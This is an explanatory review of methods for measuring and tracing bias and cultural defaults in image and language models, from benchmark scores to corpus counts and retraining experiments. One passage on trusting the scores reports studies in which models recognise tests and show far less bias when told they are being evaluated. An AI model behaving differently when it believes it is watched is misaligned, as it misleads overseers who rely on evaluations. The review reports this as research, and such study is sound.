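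Divergence can also be low because the added words hardly affect the model. Adding "for middle-aged people" may barely change the pictures of a car because few captions contain the phrase. High divergence can mislead too, because the added words can change which object the prompt refers to. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, two models produced pictures of menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". Chance also raises the scores, because two batches of 20 pictures from the same prompt will rarely match exactly. The researchers therefore ran permutation tests, which shuffle the pictures between the two prompts to see how large a score chance alone produces. About three-quarters of their 360 comparisons were statistically significant at the 1% level.

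Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, apply the idea to text. They study prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's prompt before an image model receives it. Their Contextual Markedness Score compares the rewritten version of a prompt such as "a living room" with the rewritten version of the same prompt for a named country. An encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), places sentences with similar meanings close together, and the score is

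1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) = u·v ÷ (|u| |v|).

Here u and v are the vectors for the two rewritten prompts. If they point in the same direction, the score is 0, and a cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2. The country with the lowest average score is closest to the system's unmarked default.

Urman and colleagues call this score descriptive, because a system should produce different living rooms for different countries. They are concerned that some countries get far more rewriting than others. Unlike a British prompt, an Italian one differs from the baseline in language as well as country, so part of its score may come from translation. The single distance also doesn't show what changed, whereas the divergence score can be broken down into colour, shape and so on.

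Their Cultural Flattening Score looks at which words the rewriting adds. Flattening means reducing a culture to a few recurring features, whatever the subject. The method first finds distinctive words, those that the rewriting adds often for one country and rarely for the others. *Prevalence* is the share of the country's added vocabulary that scores above a cut-off for distinctiveness. *Spread* is the share of the 280 prompts that receive at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. The final score is

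(prevalence + spread) ÷ 2.

If 140 of the 400 different words added for a country are distinctive, prevalence is 0.35. If the top ten words appear in 210 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.75 and the score is 0.55. A high spread means that the same few words appear across prompts about subjects as different as burgers, bus stops and weddings.

Urman and colleagues take only high prevalence and high spread together as a sign of flattening. The ordinary average of the two doesn't penalise imbalance, although they say they chose it for that reason. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, the same as two values of 0.5, while a geometric mean would give 0.3. The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement, though the rankings of countries stayed fairly similar when Urman and colleagues varied them. The score doesn't show whether the repeated words are stereotypes, so they read the most distinctive words themselves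 to check.

### Word associations and sentence pairs

Researchers were measuring associations in text well before chatbots existed. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, worked with word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that appear around it. Their Word-Embedding Association Test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets the score

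s(w) = average cosine with the words in A − average cosine with the words in B.

The effect size is the average s for X minus the average for Y, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. It can't exceed 2. A permutation test repeatedly splits the target words into two random groups to see how often chance gives as large a difference. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). A burger version could test whether "burger" and "cheeseburger" are closer to "beef" than "wrap" and "curry" are.

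In a related test in the paper, the strength of the association between each of 50 job names and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States. The choice of reference distribution matters here too, because the embedding is accurate compared with employment figures but biased compared with an even split.

Later tests used the probabilities that a language model gives to whole sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had American crowdworkers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. They kept 1,508 pairs. The test hides the shared words one at a time, has the model predict each from the rest of the sentence, and adds up the log probabilities. It never hides the words that differ, such as "John" and "Shaniqua", because a more common name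 could raise a sentence's score just by being common. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, added a check that the model understands the sentence at all. After "Girls tend to be more" come three options, "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score, ss, is the percentage of cases in which "soft" beats "determined", and the language modelling score, lms, is the percentage in which a meaningful option beats the meaningless one. The combined score is

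icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) ÷ 50.

A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 gets a combined score of 72. A model that picks at random has a perfect ss of 50, but its lms is also 50, so its combined score is only 50.

Percentages like these hide how strong each preference is. A model that finds "beef" 30 times as likely as "lentils" and one that favours it by 51 to 49 both count as choosing beef. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, therefore also use the log-probability difference,

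average of (log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(anti-stereotyped sentence)),

after adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, the two beef preferences would score 3.4 and 0.04.

Flawed test sentences can distort the results. One pair in the CrowS-Pairs paper compares people from the Middle East with "People from the Canada". The bad grammar makes the second sentence less probable, so a model may favour the stereotype regardless of what it has learned about either group. Nangia and colleagues report that independent checkers accepted 80% of a sample of CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of a sample from StereoSet. Researchers have since revised some of the English pairs, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that CrowS-Pairs is centred on the United States and that short, isolated sentences miss biases that depend on context.

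### Surprisal and the MARB dataset

Most of these text tests measure stereotypes, but Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, study attributes that people leave unstated because they are assumed. Their dataset contains 28,500 sentences from web text that mention "a person", "a woman" or "a man". Software inserts a descriptor into each one, so that "I was talking to a woman" becomes "I was talking to a straight woman" or "a trans woman". The original sentence is unmarked, and the versions with a descriptor are marked.

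The measure is based on surprisal, the −log p that training lowers. A sentence's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprisal per token. The test compares the perplexity of the marked and unmarked versions of each sentence, ranks the differences by size, and reports a rank-biserial correlation. This correlation is +1 if the descriptor made every sentence more surprising and −1 if it made every sentence less surprising.

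In six language models, including BERT and Llama, every descriptor tested raised perplexity, as expected, since people usually leave such details out. The increase was generally smaller for "woman" than for "man", especially with "Asian", so the models had assigned a higher probability to a mention of race or sexuality when the person was a woman. The same pattern appears in a 20-billion-word news corpus, where "Asian" comes before about 13 of every 10,000 uses of "woman" and about 5 of every 10,000 uses of "man". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman may itself count as marked, which makes writers more willing to mention other departures from the norm.

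The measure has a technical weakness because inserting a word changes a sentence's length, and perplexity depends partly on length. It also reflects what people mention more than what they think is common. In the earlier example of reporting bias, 4.5 of every 100 burgers got the label "beef" and 9.5 got "plant-based". A model that had learned those rates would give "beef" a surprisal of 4.5 bits and "plant-based" 3.4, even though beef burgers were nine times as common. This is an advantage for MARB, because low surprisal on the rarer kind is a sign that speakers treat it as marked.

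### Associations in the corpus

To trace a default to its source, researchers need a measure for the corpus as well. A common one is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ (P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))).

Yahia and colleagues count two words as appearing together when they are within 40 words of each other. They take a group's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the stereotyped word and subtract its PMI with an anti-stereotyped word. They then test whether models favour the stereotype more when the difference is larger.

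PMI corrects for how common each word is, which can hide what drives a default. Suppose that in a corpus of a million words, "burger" appears 2,000 times, "beef" 1,000 times and "lentil" 100 times, and that 500 of the mentions of "burger" have "beef" nearby and 40 have "lentil". The PMI is 8.0 for beef and only slightly lower, 7.6, for lentils, because 40 of the 100 mentions of "lentil" occur near "burger". But a model learning to predict the patty will see more than twelve times as many examples with beef. With a window this wide, two rare and unrelated words would score about 6.3 instead of 0, so the difference between two scores is more informative than either score alone.

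### How far to trust the scores

Small changes in wording can change a result considerably. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested which pronouns six open models use for a person with traits such as long hair or a moustache. They varied whether the prompt contained an explicit instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For most models, these changes moved around half the probability from one pronoun to another, usually towards "they" and away from "he". Slight edits to prompts from earlier studies often shifted the measured bias and sometimes reversed it. Making a model choose a single answer also tended to exaggerate the bias, much as greedy decoding turns a 60% preference into 100%.

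These results might mean that models behave better when they recognise a test, though Gao and Kreiss don't claim that. Mentioning a "gendered pronoun" in a prompt changes the question, so some change in the answers is reasonable. Wording also affects picture audits, but apparently less. When Choi and colleagues replaced "for women" and similar phrases with "designed for women", the average difference between groups fell by about 11%.

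Models can nevertheless recognise some tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use the internal activity of any of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, though with limited accuracy. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's values sway its answers, found that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. Without the note, most of them showed little sign of suspecting a test. It is hard to establish how often models suspect a test in general, because the methods for detecting this are unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that questions that reveal such awareness well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

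Whether a prompt looks like a test matters less for the burger audit, because an ordinary user might type "a burger". A question about whether girls are softer than boys looks much more like a test.

A more serious objection is that a model's benchmark scores may not predict how it behaves in use. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames. When the models guessed people's status from surnames alone, seven of the eight gave elite surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than common ones. The gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 62 percentage points. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose records were identical except for their names. The effect of an elite name was practically zero in five models, and none consistently favored elite names.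 Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the status association and the effect of surnames on decisions was 0.20.

Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval around 0.20 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the decisions showed little bias to predict. But other studies also suggest that bias measured in one setting may not predict bias in another. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that tests detect bias perfectly in artificial sentence pairs but score only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning and found a correlation of only 0.61 between the bias scores for individual prompts. Multiple-choice tests can also fail because models favour particular answer letters.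 Yahia and colleagues found a strong preference of this kind in smaller models, whose bias scores came out near zero because the stereotyped answers were spread evenly across the letters.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that many of the weak correlations come from poor comparisons. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies used one kind of measure for the model and another for the task. Using the same measures for both, it found that biases in pre-trained models can carry over to prompted tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding stronger links when models respond to prompts or write summaries than when developers retrain them for a task.

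The surname result may also apply less to defaults than to decisions. Abdullah X gave the models a full record for every applicant, so they had better evidence than a surname. A request for "a burger" or "a doctor" contains no such record, so the association can affect the output more.

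## Evidence from counting what is in the training data

An audit of a model's outputs can show a bias towards beef, men or American spelling, but not where it came from. To investigate the source, researchers count what the training corpus contains and compare the counts with the model's outputs. This works only for corpora that outsiders can search, so most of the studies below use open corpora and older or smaller models.

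### Where the text and pictures come from

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive omits pages that require a login, including a lot of social media. Developers then filter the archive, and one widely used filtered version, C4, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). A newspaper's burger recipe is therefore more likely to reach a model than a description of last night's burger in a private group chat.

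Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a country to each of 30.9 billion documents in two open web corpora, using only clues in the page's address, such as a ".fr" ending or a "/uk/" in the path. They could place 25.61% of the documents. Some regions had over a hundred times as much text as others. The largest group they analysed was English text linked to the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa text linked to Malawi came to 546. Britain's lead is probably an artefact, because American sites mostly use ".com", which doesn't identify a country. Even the most confident labels matched the region a page declared only 41.4% of the time. The audit is good evidence that coverage is very uneven, but its figures for any one country's share are unreliable.

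Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, cite estimates that English makes up 50–60% of the web, but about 93% of GPT-3's training data and 90% of Llama 2's. To compare varieties of English, they collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including spellings in "-ize" and "-ise". In the six pre-training corpora they checked, the average share of American forms ranged from 73% to 87% for spelling and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary. In 21 post-training datasets, 76% of all matches were American.

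The models' outputs also lean American. When ten models answered questions in "English", a classifier judged 66% to 79% of each model's answers to be American. Asking for British English reduced GPT-4o's American share from 79% to 45% on one set of questions. The same request reduced the share for StableLM, a small model from a British developer, only from 74% to 70%. StableLM's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, split every test word as GPT-4's did. Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that developers can pass on American conventions by reusing one another's tokenizers.

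The caption is often the best clue to a picture's location. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as a house or a flag, from three large collections. A language model identified the country from any place names, and a classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the remaining pictures, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share had a correlation of 0.82 with its GDP. But South America's share rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions from one of the collections.

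*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a less lopsided distribution. In DataComp1B, which both audits cover, the United States comes first with only 13.55% of the captions that could be matched to a country, so the top three countries together hold at most 41%. The 48.0% figure comes from three pooled collections and covers only 20 things, so the two results need not agree, but the gap shows how much the method matters. In another collection, CC12M, Iceland comes first, perhaps because of repeated content. Both audits miss captions that name no place. Because of reporting bias, a family in Ohio may write "our house" where a tourist writes "a house in Peru", so the true American share could be higher.

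*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of people. It used software to find and label almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images from the web. The software labelled about 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, four times as many as Black people, the next-largest group. It gave more than half no racial or ethnic label. The labels describe appearance, and two human checkers agreed with each other on race and ethnicity only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

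The captions also link some groups to crime. Among pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole collection. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of White people was 22% lower.

### Tracing foods back to documents

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traced individual foods and garments from a model's answers to its training documents. The study used OLMo-7B because its training corpus, Dolma, was public and searchable. For each of 110 cultures, the model completed sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", including versions with "he" and "she". This gave 300 answers per culture about food, and a similar prompt gave 300 per culture about clothing. A second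 language model picked out the foods and garments in these answers, including 2,370 different foods.

Their method, MEMOED, decides whether the model memorised the link between a culture and an item, such as India and biryani. It first checks each document that mentions both and calculates

log₂ (mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures).

A page with six mentions of India and three of other countries scores 1. A document that scores 0 or more counts as evidence for the link if the two terms appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B can process at once. If the score is between −1 and 0, the terms must be within two sentences of each other.

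MEMOED next divides the number of documents that count by the number that mention biryani. Without this division, a common food could seem closely linked to many cultures just because it appears so often. MEMOED then compares the results for all the cultures whose answers included biryani, and treats the link as memorised if a culture's result is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Biryani is memorised for India by this test, while roast turkey is not memorised for any culture. When there are five or fewer cultures to compare, MEMOED picks the culture with the highest result, provided that result exceeds 1/110.

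When a food comes up for six or seven cultures, none of them can pass this rule, because no single value among seven can be more than about 2.45 standard deviations above the average. MEMOED therefore misses some memorised foods. Lowering the threshold to 2 left the main correlation almost unchanged, however, so these misses probably don't affect the broad findings.

About 46% of the foods, including miso soup and pho, were memorised for some culture, but such foods made up only about 4% of the answers. Only 98 foods, including chicken, rice and meat, came up for at least half of the cultures, and they accounted for 79.2% of the answers. For clothing, the equivalent figure was 91.1%. The paper doesn't list all 98 foods or mention burgers, so it doesn't show whether a burger is one of the model's defaults.

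Li and colleagues attribute the repetition to frequency. Among the 98 foods, those that appeared more often in the corpus tended to come up in answers about more cultures, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.36 when they counted documents instead of occurrences, so frequency leaves much of the variation unexplained. Cultures that the corpus mentions more often also had more memorised foods (correlation 0.67). Memorised foods made up 42.2% of the food answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Items from well-covered cultures also appeared in answers about other cultures, as when the model described Koreans wearing kimonos.

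The answers are too similar for such different places, although the repeated foods are not necessarily wrong, since people eat chicken in most of the 110 cultures. A better test of bias would be whether the answers include a food that is common in the corpus but rare in the country concerned, such as a beef burger for an Indian neighbour.

MEMOED can also miss the influence of a culture whose products have spread everywhere. The United States is one of the countries the corpus mentions most, yet nearly 96% of the answers about American clothing contained only garments, such as jeans and shirts, that came up for at least half of the cultures. Writers may have little reason to call jeans American. Similarly, even if OLMo-7B learned about burgers mostly from American pages, MEMOED would not link them to the United States unless those pages often mentioned the country.

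### Why Arabic is harder

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that in Arabic, models do not always handle a name better the more often it appears in the corpus, so frequency does not explain everything. They collected 58,086 names of foods, people, places and other things from Arab and Western cultures, each in Arabic and English, and 367 contexts to put them in.

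One test uses sentences that only an Arab item fits, such as one about cooking an Arab lunch. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a Western item a higher probability than an Arab one, so the ideal is 0%. Models generally scored better in English than in Arabic, with scores falling to 15–30% for names and places, but they did badly on food and drink in both languages.

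In a second test, Llama 3.3 70B had to pick out the item from a passage. In Arabic, it found 95.6% of Western places and 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it found 99.9% and 98.6%. For food in Arabic, it found about 84% of both Western and Arab items, so the size of the gap depends on the kind of item.

Accuracy on Arab items was highest for those that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web corpus. It was lower for very rare items, as the frequency account predicts, but it also fell for those that appeared more than a million times. This drop was much steeper in Arabic.

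Naous and Xu give related reasons. One is that many Arab names are also ordinary words. The dish makloube shares its Arabic spelling with an adjective meaning "flipped", whereas the Arabic spelling of "lasagna" refers only to lasagna. The largest models found almost 90% of the most frequently mentioned Arab places whose names had one meaning, but barely 70% of those whose names had several. Another reason is that Farsi, Urdu and other languages also use the Arabic script. One Moroccan town's name, for example, matches the Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy was lower for names that appeared more often in text in those languages. Personal names were less affected, perhaps because Farsi and Urdu speakers use them as names too.

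The third reason is tokenization. Tokenizers tend to give frequent words a single token and split rare ones into pieces. The dish makloube and the adjective "flipped" are the same word in Arabic, so they may share a token, and the model then has only the context to tell them apart. Models did worst on Arab places with one-token names, especially when the token had other meanings. They also did badly when their vocabularies had very many Arabic tokens, because a larger vocabulary turns more of these ambiguous words into single tokens.

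Frequency is still relevant, but these problems show that how often a word appears can differ greatly from how often people mention the thing. English has the same problem on a smaller scale. Turkey is one of MEMOED's 110 cultures and roast turkey is one of its foods, so a search that ignored capital letters would link the bird to the country. However, Naous and Xu mostly tested whether models recognise an item, and a model that fails to recognise makloube in a passage may still suggest it for dinner.

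### How much image counts predict

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test how well gender counts in LAION-400M predict the bias of image models. For each of about 2,600 words for occupations, roles and traits, they found the captions containing the word and kept the pictures that showed only men or only women. They measured the data's leaning by the share of these pictures that showed women. They then used two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw "A picture of a ..." for each word, collecting up to 100 clear pictures of a single person. They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, by checking whether it matched each word more closely to pictures of women or of men.

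The gender leaning of the data and that of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.80. Squaring this gives an R² of about 64%, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For CLIP, R² ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on the pictures of men and women used. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that simple counts predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The rest of the bias may come from indirect associations, such as those between words that often appear together, or from the training process. Their results for race were inconclusive, because too few captions paired the test words with pictures of people who weren't White.

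The 60–70% figure measures how well the counts predict the differences between words, so it doesn't mean that the data cause 60–70% of the stereotype about nurses or engineers. It also doesn't measure whether the model amplifies imbalances in the data. If women appeared in 45% of the training pictures for one job and 40% for another, but in 40% and 30% of the pictures the model drew, the model would have doubled both gaps from an even split. If it did this for every job, R² would still be 100%.

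### The amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification directly for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, by now an old model. For each occupation, they calculated

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive result means that the outputs are further from an even split. They left out occupations whose imbalance switched direction. On average, the outputs were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the data.

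This is puzzling because prediction training rewards a model for matching the data. Seshadri and colleagues traced most of the difference to wording. Their prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never stated a gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. Caption writers also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected, doing so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones.

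Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the ones the model generated, which is 15 points of amplification by the formula. But they appeared in 40% of the training pictures whose captions stated a gender and only 10% of those whose captions didn't. The prompt resembles the captions that didn't state a gender, and compared with those pictures, the amplification is zero.

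| Training pictures used | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All with the occupation in the caption | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Those whose captions don't state a gender | Same | 8.66 points |
| Those whose captions are most like the prompts | Same | 6.76 points |
| Those that meet both conditions | Same | 4.35 points |
| All with the occupation in the caption | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

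Matching the wording removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The last row needs caution, because a caption that says "female mechanic" practically guarantees a picture of a woman. When the researchers prompted only with captions that didn't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points. The remaining amplification varies with the prompt. With both conditions met, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

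The same would happen with the invented corpus in which beef made up 90% of all burgers but 99.4% of those that writers simply called "burger". A model that matched the second figure would seem to amplify the default by 9.4 points compared with the first. The full corpus is therefore a poor baseline for a short prompt. Whichever baseline is used, someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time.

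### What the counts leave open

A correlation between counts in a corpus and a model's outputs doesn't show that one caused the other. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION, but its early versions interpret prompts with part of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a separate collection. If both collections link nurses with women, counts from LAION will predict Stable Diffusion's pictures even if much of the association came through CLIP. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't measure CLIP's contribution because its training data are not public.

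In all five model families that Nayeem and Rafiei compared, the preference for American forms was stronger in the post-trained version. The post-training datasets they examined also favour American forms, but they say it would take a controlled intervention to prove that the data caused the stronger preference.

Unpublished training data limits this kind of evidence. Naous and Xu had to use mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, as a stand-in for the unpublished data behind most of their models, so they can't rule out that some names are much rarer or more common in the real data. Li and colleagues could run MEMOED only on OLMo models, and they don't know whether their findings hold for other model families. Outsiders can't repeat the test on leading commercial models without access to the training data.

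Open collections also have gaps. LAION publishes links instead of images, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover only about 91% of the pictures in LAION-400M. That is still enough to count burger captions, which could show whether "burger" without a qualifier usually accompanies pictures of beef burgers. Researchers would have to train a model on different captions to find out whether they would change the default.

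## Evidence from training models on different data

Researchers can test whether a corpus causes a model's defaults by training several models that differ only in their data, or by changing the data partway through training. They can also test a single model's checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during training. Large models cost too much to train repeatedly, so most of this work uses small ones. Most of it also measures stereotypes, using the sentence pairs of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and provides little evidence about everyday defaults, such as the assumption that a hamburger is made of beef.

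### How early bias appears

Yahia and colleagues tested over 780 checkpoints from several families of open models. Much of their evidence comes from OLMo 2, whose developers published checkpoints from every stage of training. The table shows how the 1-billion-parameter version's score on a revised CrowS-Pairs changed during training. A higher percentage means more stereotyped choices.

| Checkpoint | Pre-training completed | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
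|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 100% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise came in the first 0.5% of pre-training, and almost nine-tenths in the first 7%. For the rest of pre-training, the score stayed between about 57% and 61%. The model was still learning, as shown by the fall in its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 6.6 at step 130,000 to 4.8 at the end. The larger OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, also acquired most of their bias early.

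The plateau may partly result from how bias was measured, because the percentage of pairs can stay level while the preferences grow stronger. *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, a study of an older open model, Pythia-6.9B, found that the model became more confident in predicting "male" than "female" as training went on. Stopping training early would have made the model fairer but lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA by 1.7%.

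Another problem is that a score of 50% does not reliably indicate neutrality, at least for single categories. In the religion column, the untrained model favoured the stereotyped sentence in only a fifth of the pairs, although it had learned nothing about any religion. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so its choices probably depend on how the software divides each sentence into tokens. During training, the religion score more than doubled but still ended below 50%, which by the usual reading would mean that the model opposes religious stereotypes. The change in score during training is more informative.

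Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which models pick up in the same way as the rest of the language. To test this, they correlated the model's preferences with the differences in pointwise mutual information described earlier, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2's pre-training, the correlation was consistently positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks. It then rose sharply and stayed fairly stable, including through post-training.

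This is only a correlation, but it is better evidence than a match between overall totals because it shows that individual associations appear in both the corpus and the model.

### Different recipes and different seeds

To study the effect of the data, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models from the DataDecide project. All have about 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, but each used a different mix of data sources and filters. All 25 scored above 50% on both benchmarks, with scores ranging from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet.

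Removing Reddit posts from the Dolma corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but the race score rose on one and fell on the other. For the Falcon+CC corpus, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points. For DCLM-Baseline, the same filter lowered that score by 1.85 points but raised the StereoSet score by 1.00. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effect of a data change depends on the corpus and the type of bias.

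Chance could produce much of this pattern. The researchers also tested ten copies of Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Across the ten copies, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. Two runs on identical data could therefore differ by twice that, about 3.4 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.4 on StereoSet.

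| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC for quality | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline for quality | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline for educational value | −7.15 | −1.95 |
| *Plausible difference from seeds alone* | *±3.4* | *±2.4* |

The last row is only a rough guide because it assumes that the seed affects results as much in the DataDecide models as in the smaller Pythia ones. On that assumption, the overall effect of removing Reddit is indistinguishable from zero. The changes in single categories are no more certain, because the comparison includes only one run per recipe and the range across seeds on CrowS-Pairs was 4.4 points for gender and 6.7 for race. The rise in Falcon+CC is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but a few differences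 of that size are likely to arise by chance among 25 recipes.

The filter for educational text is the most likely to have a real effect. DataDecide includes four versions of it, which keep different shares of DCLM-Baseline, and all four lowered both scores. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a separate collection of educational web pages, scored an unremarkable 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. Training models with the strictest filter on several random seeds would show whether it lowers the scores.

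Choosing among random seeds does not work as a remedy for bias. Of the copies of Pythia trained with different seeds, those that scored closest to 50% on one benchmark were not the closest on the other, and their ranking kept changing during training.

### Small models as a cheap test bed

Small models make it practical to repeat training runs with proper controls. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses models from a research competition that limits the training text to about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard or read. Training one of these BabyLMs takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older and larger model of similar design. The small model's bias developed early and then levelled off, as OLMo 2's did.

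Trhlik and colleagues then changed the corpus before training. For every sentence that contained a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Averaged across CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the resulting model was clearly less biased than one trained on the original text. As a control, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences and trained another model on that corpus. Its bias fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance, not the extra text. Four runs with different seeds gave consistent results.

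The researchers tested toxic language in the same way. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful, and deleting them reduced bias substantially, more than deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely barely helped, perhaps because the model introduced its own biases. A third method, randomly swapping references to race and gender throughout the corpus, reduced bias more than adding gender-reversed copies did.

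The same design could be used to test a model's default burger. A researcher could add a lentil version of every sentence about a beef burger, retrain the model, and count how many of its burger recipes use beef and how many use lentils. Comparing the results with those of a control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences, would show whether the lentil sentences caused any change.

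Results from a BabyLM are useful only if larger models respond in the same way. Trhlik and colleagues applied six existing debiasing methods to both BERT and a BabyLM, some in separate versions for gender and race, and found a correlation of 0.981 between the changes in the two models. That figure probably overstates the similarity, because they used canonical correlation, which weights the measures of bias and performance to make the match as close as possible, and a close match is easy to get with so few methods. For another BabyLM, trained for far longer, the correlation was only 0.796. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods and then checking those methods on larger models.

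### Changing the data late in training

An experiment in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, suggests that later data still matters, even if models acquire most of their bias in the first few percent of pre-training. The researchers took checkpoints saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training, when 7% of it remained. They reran that last part on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for one of them they also changed the last 21%.

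The gender bias score on CrowS-Pairs fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started with more bias. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns with stereotypically male or female jobs, the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Its general language ability declined only slightly.

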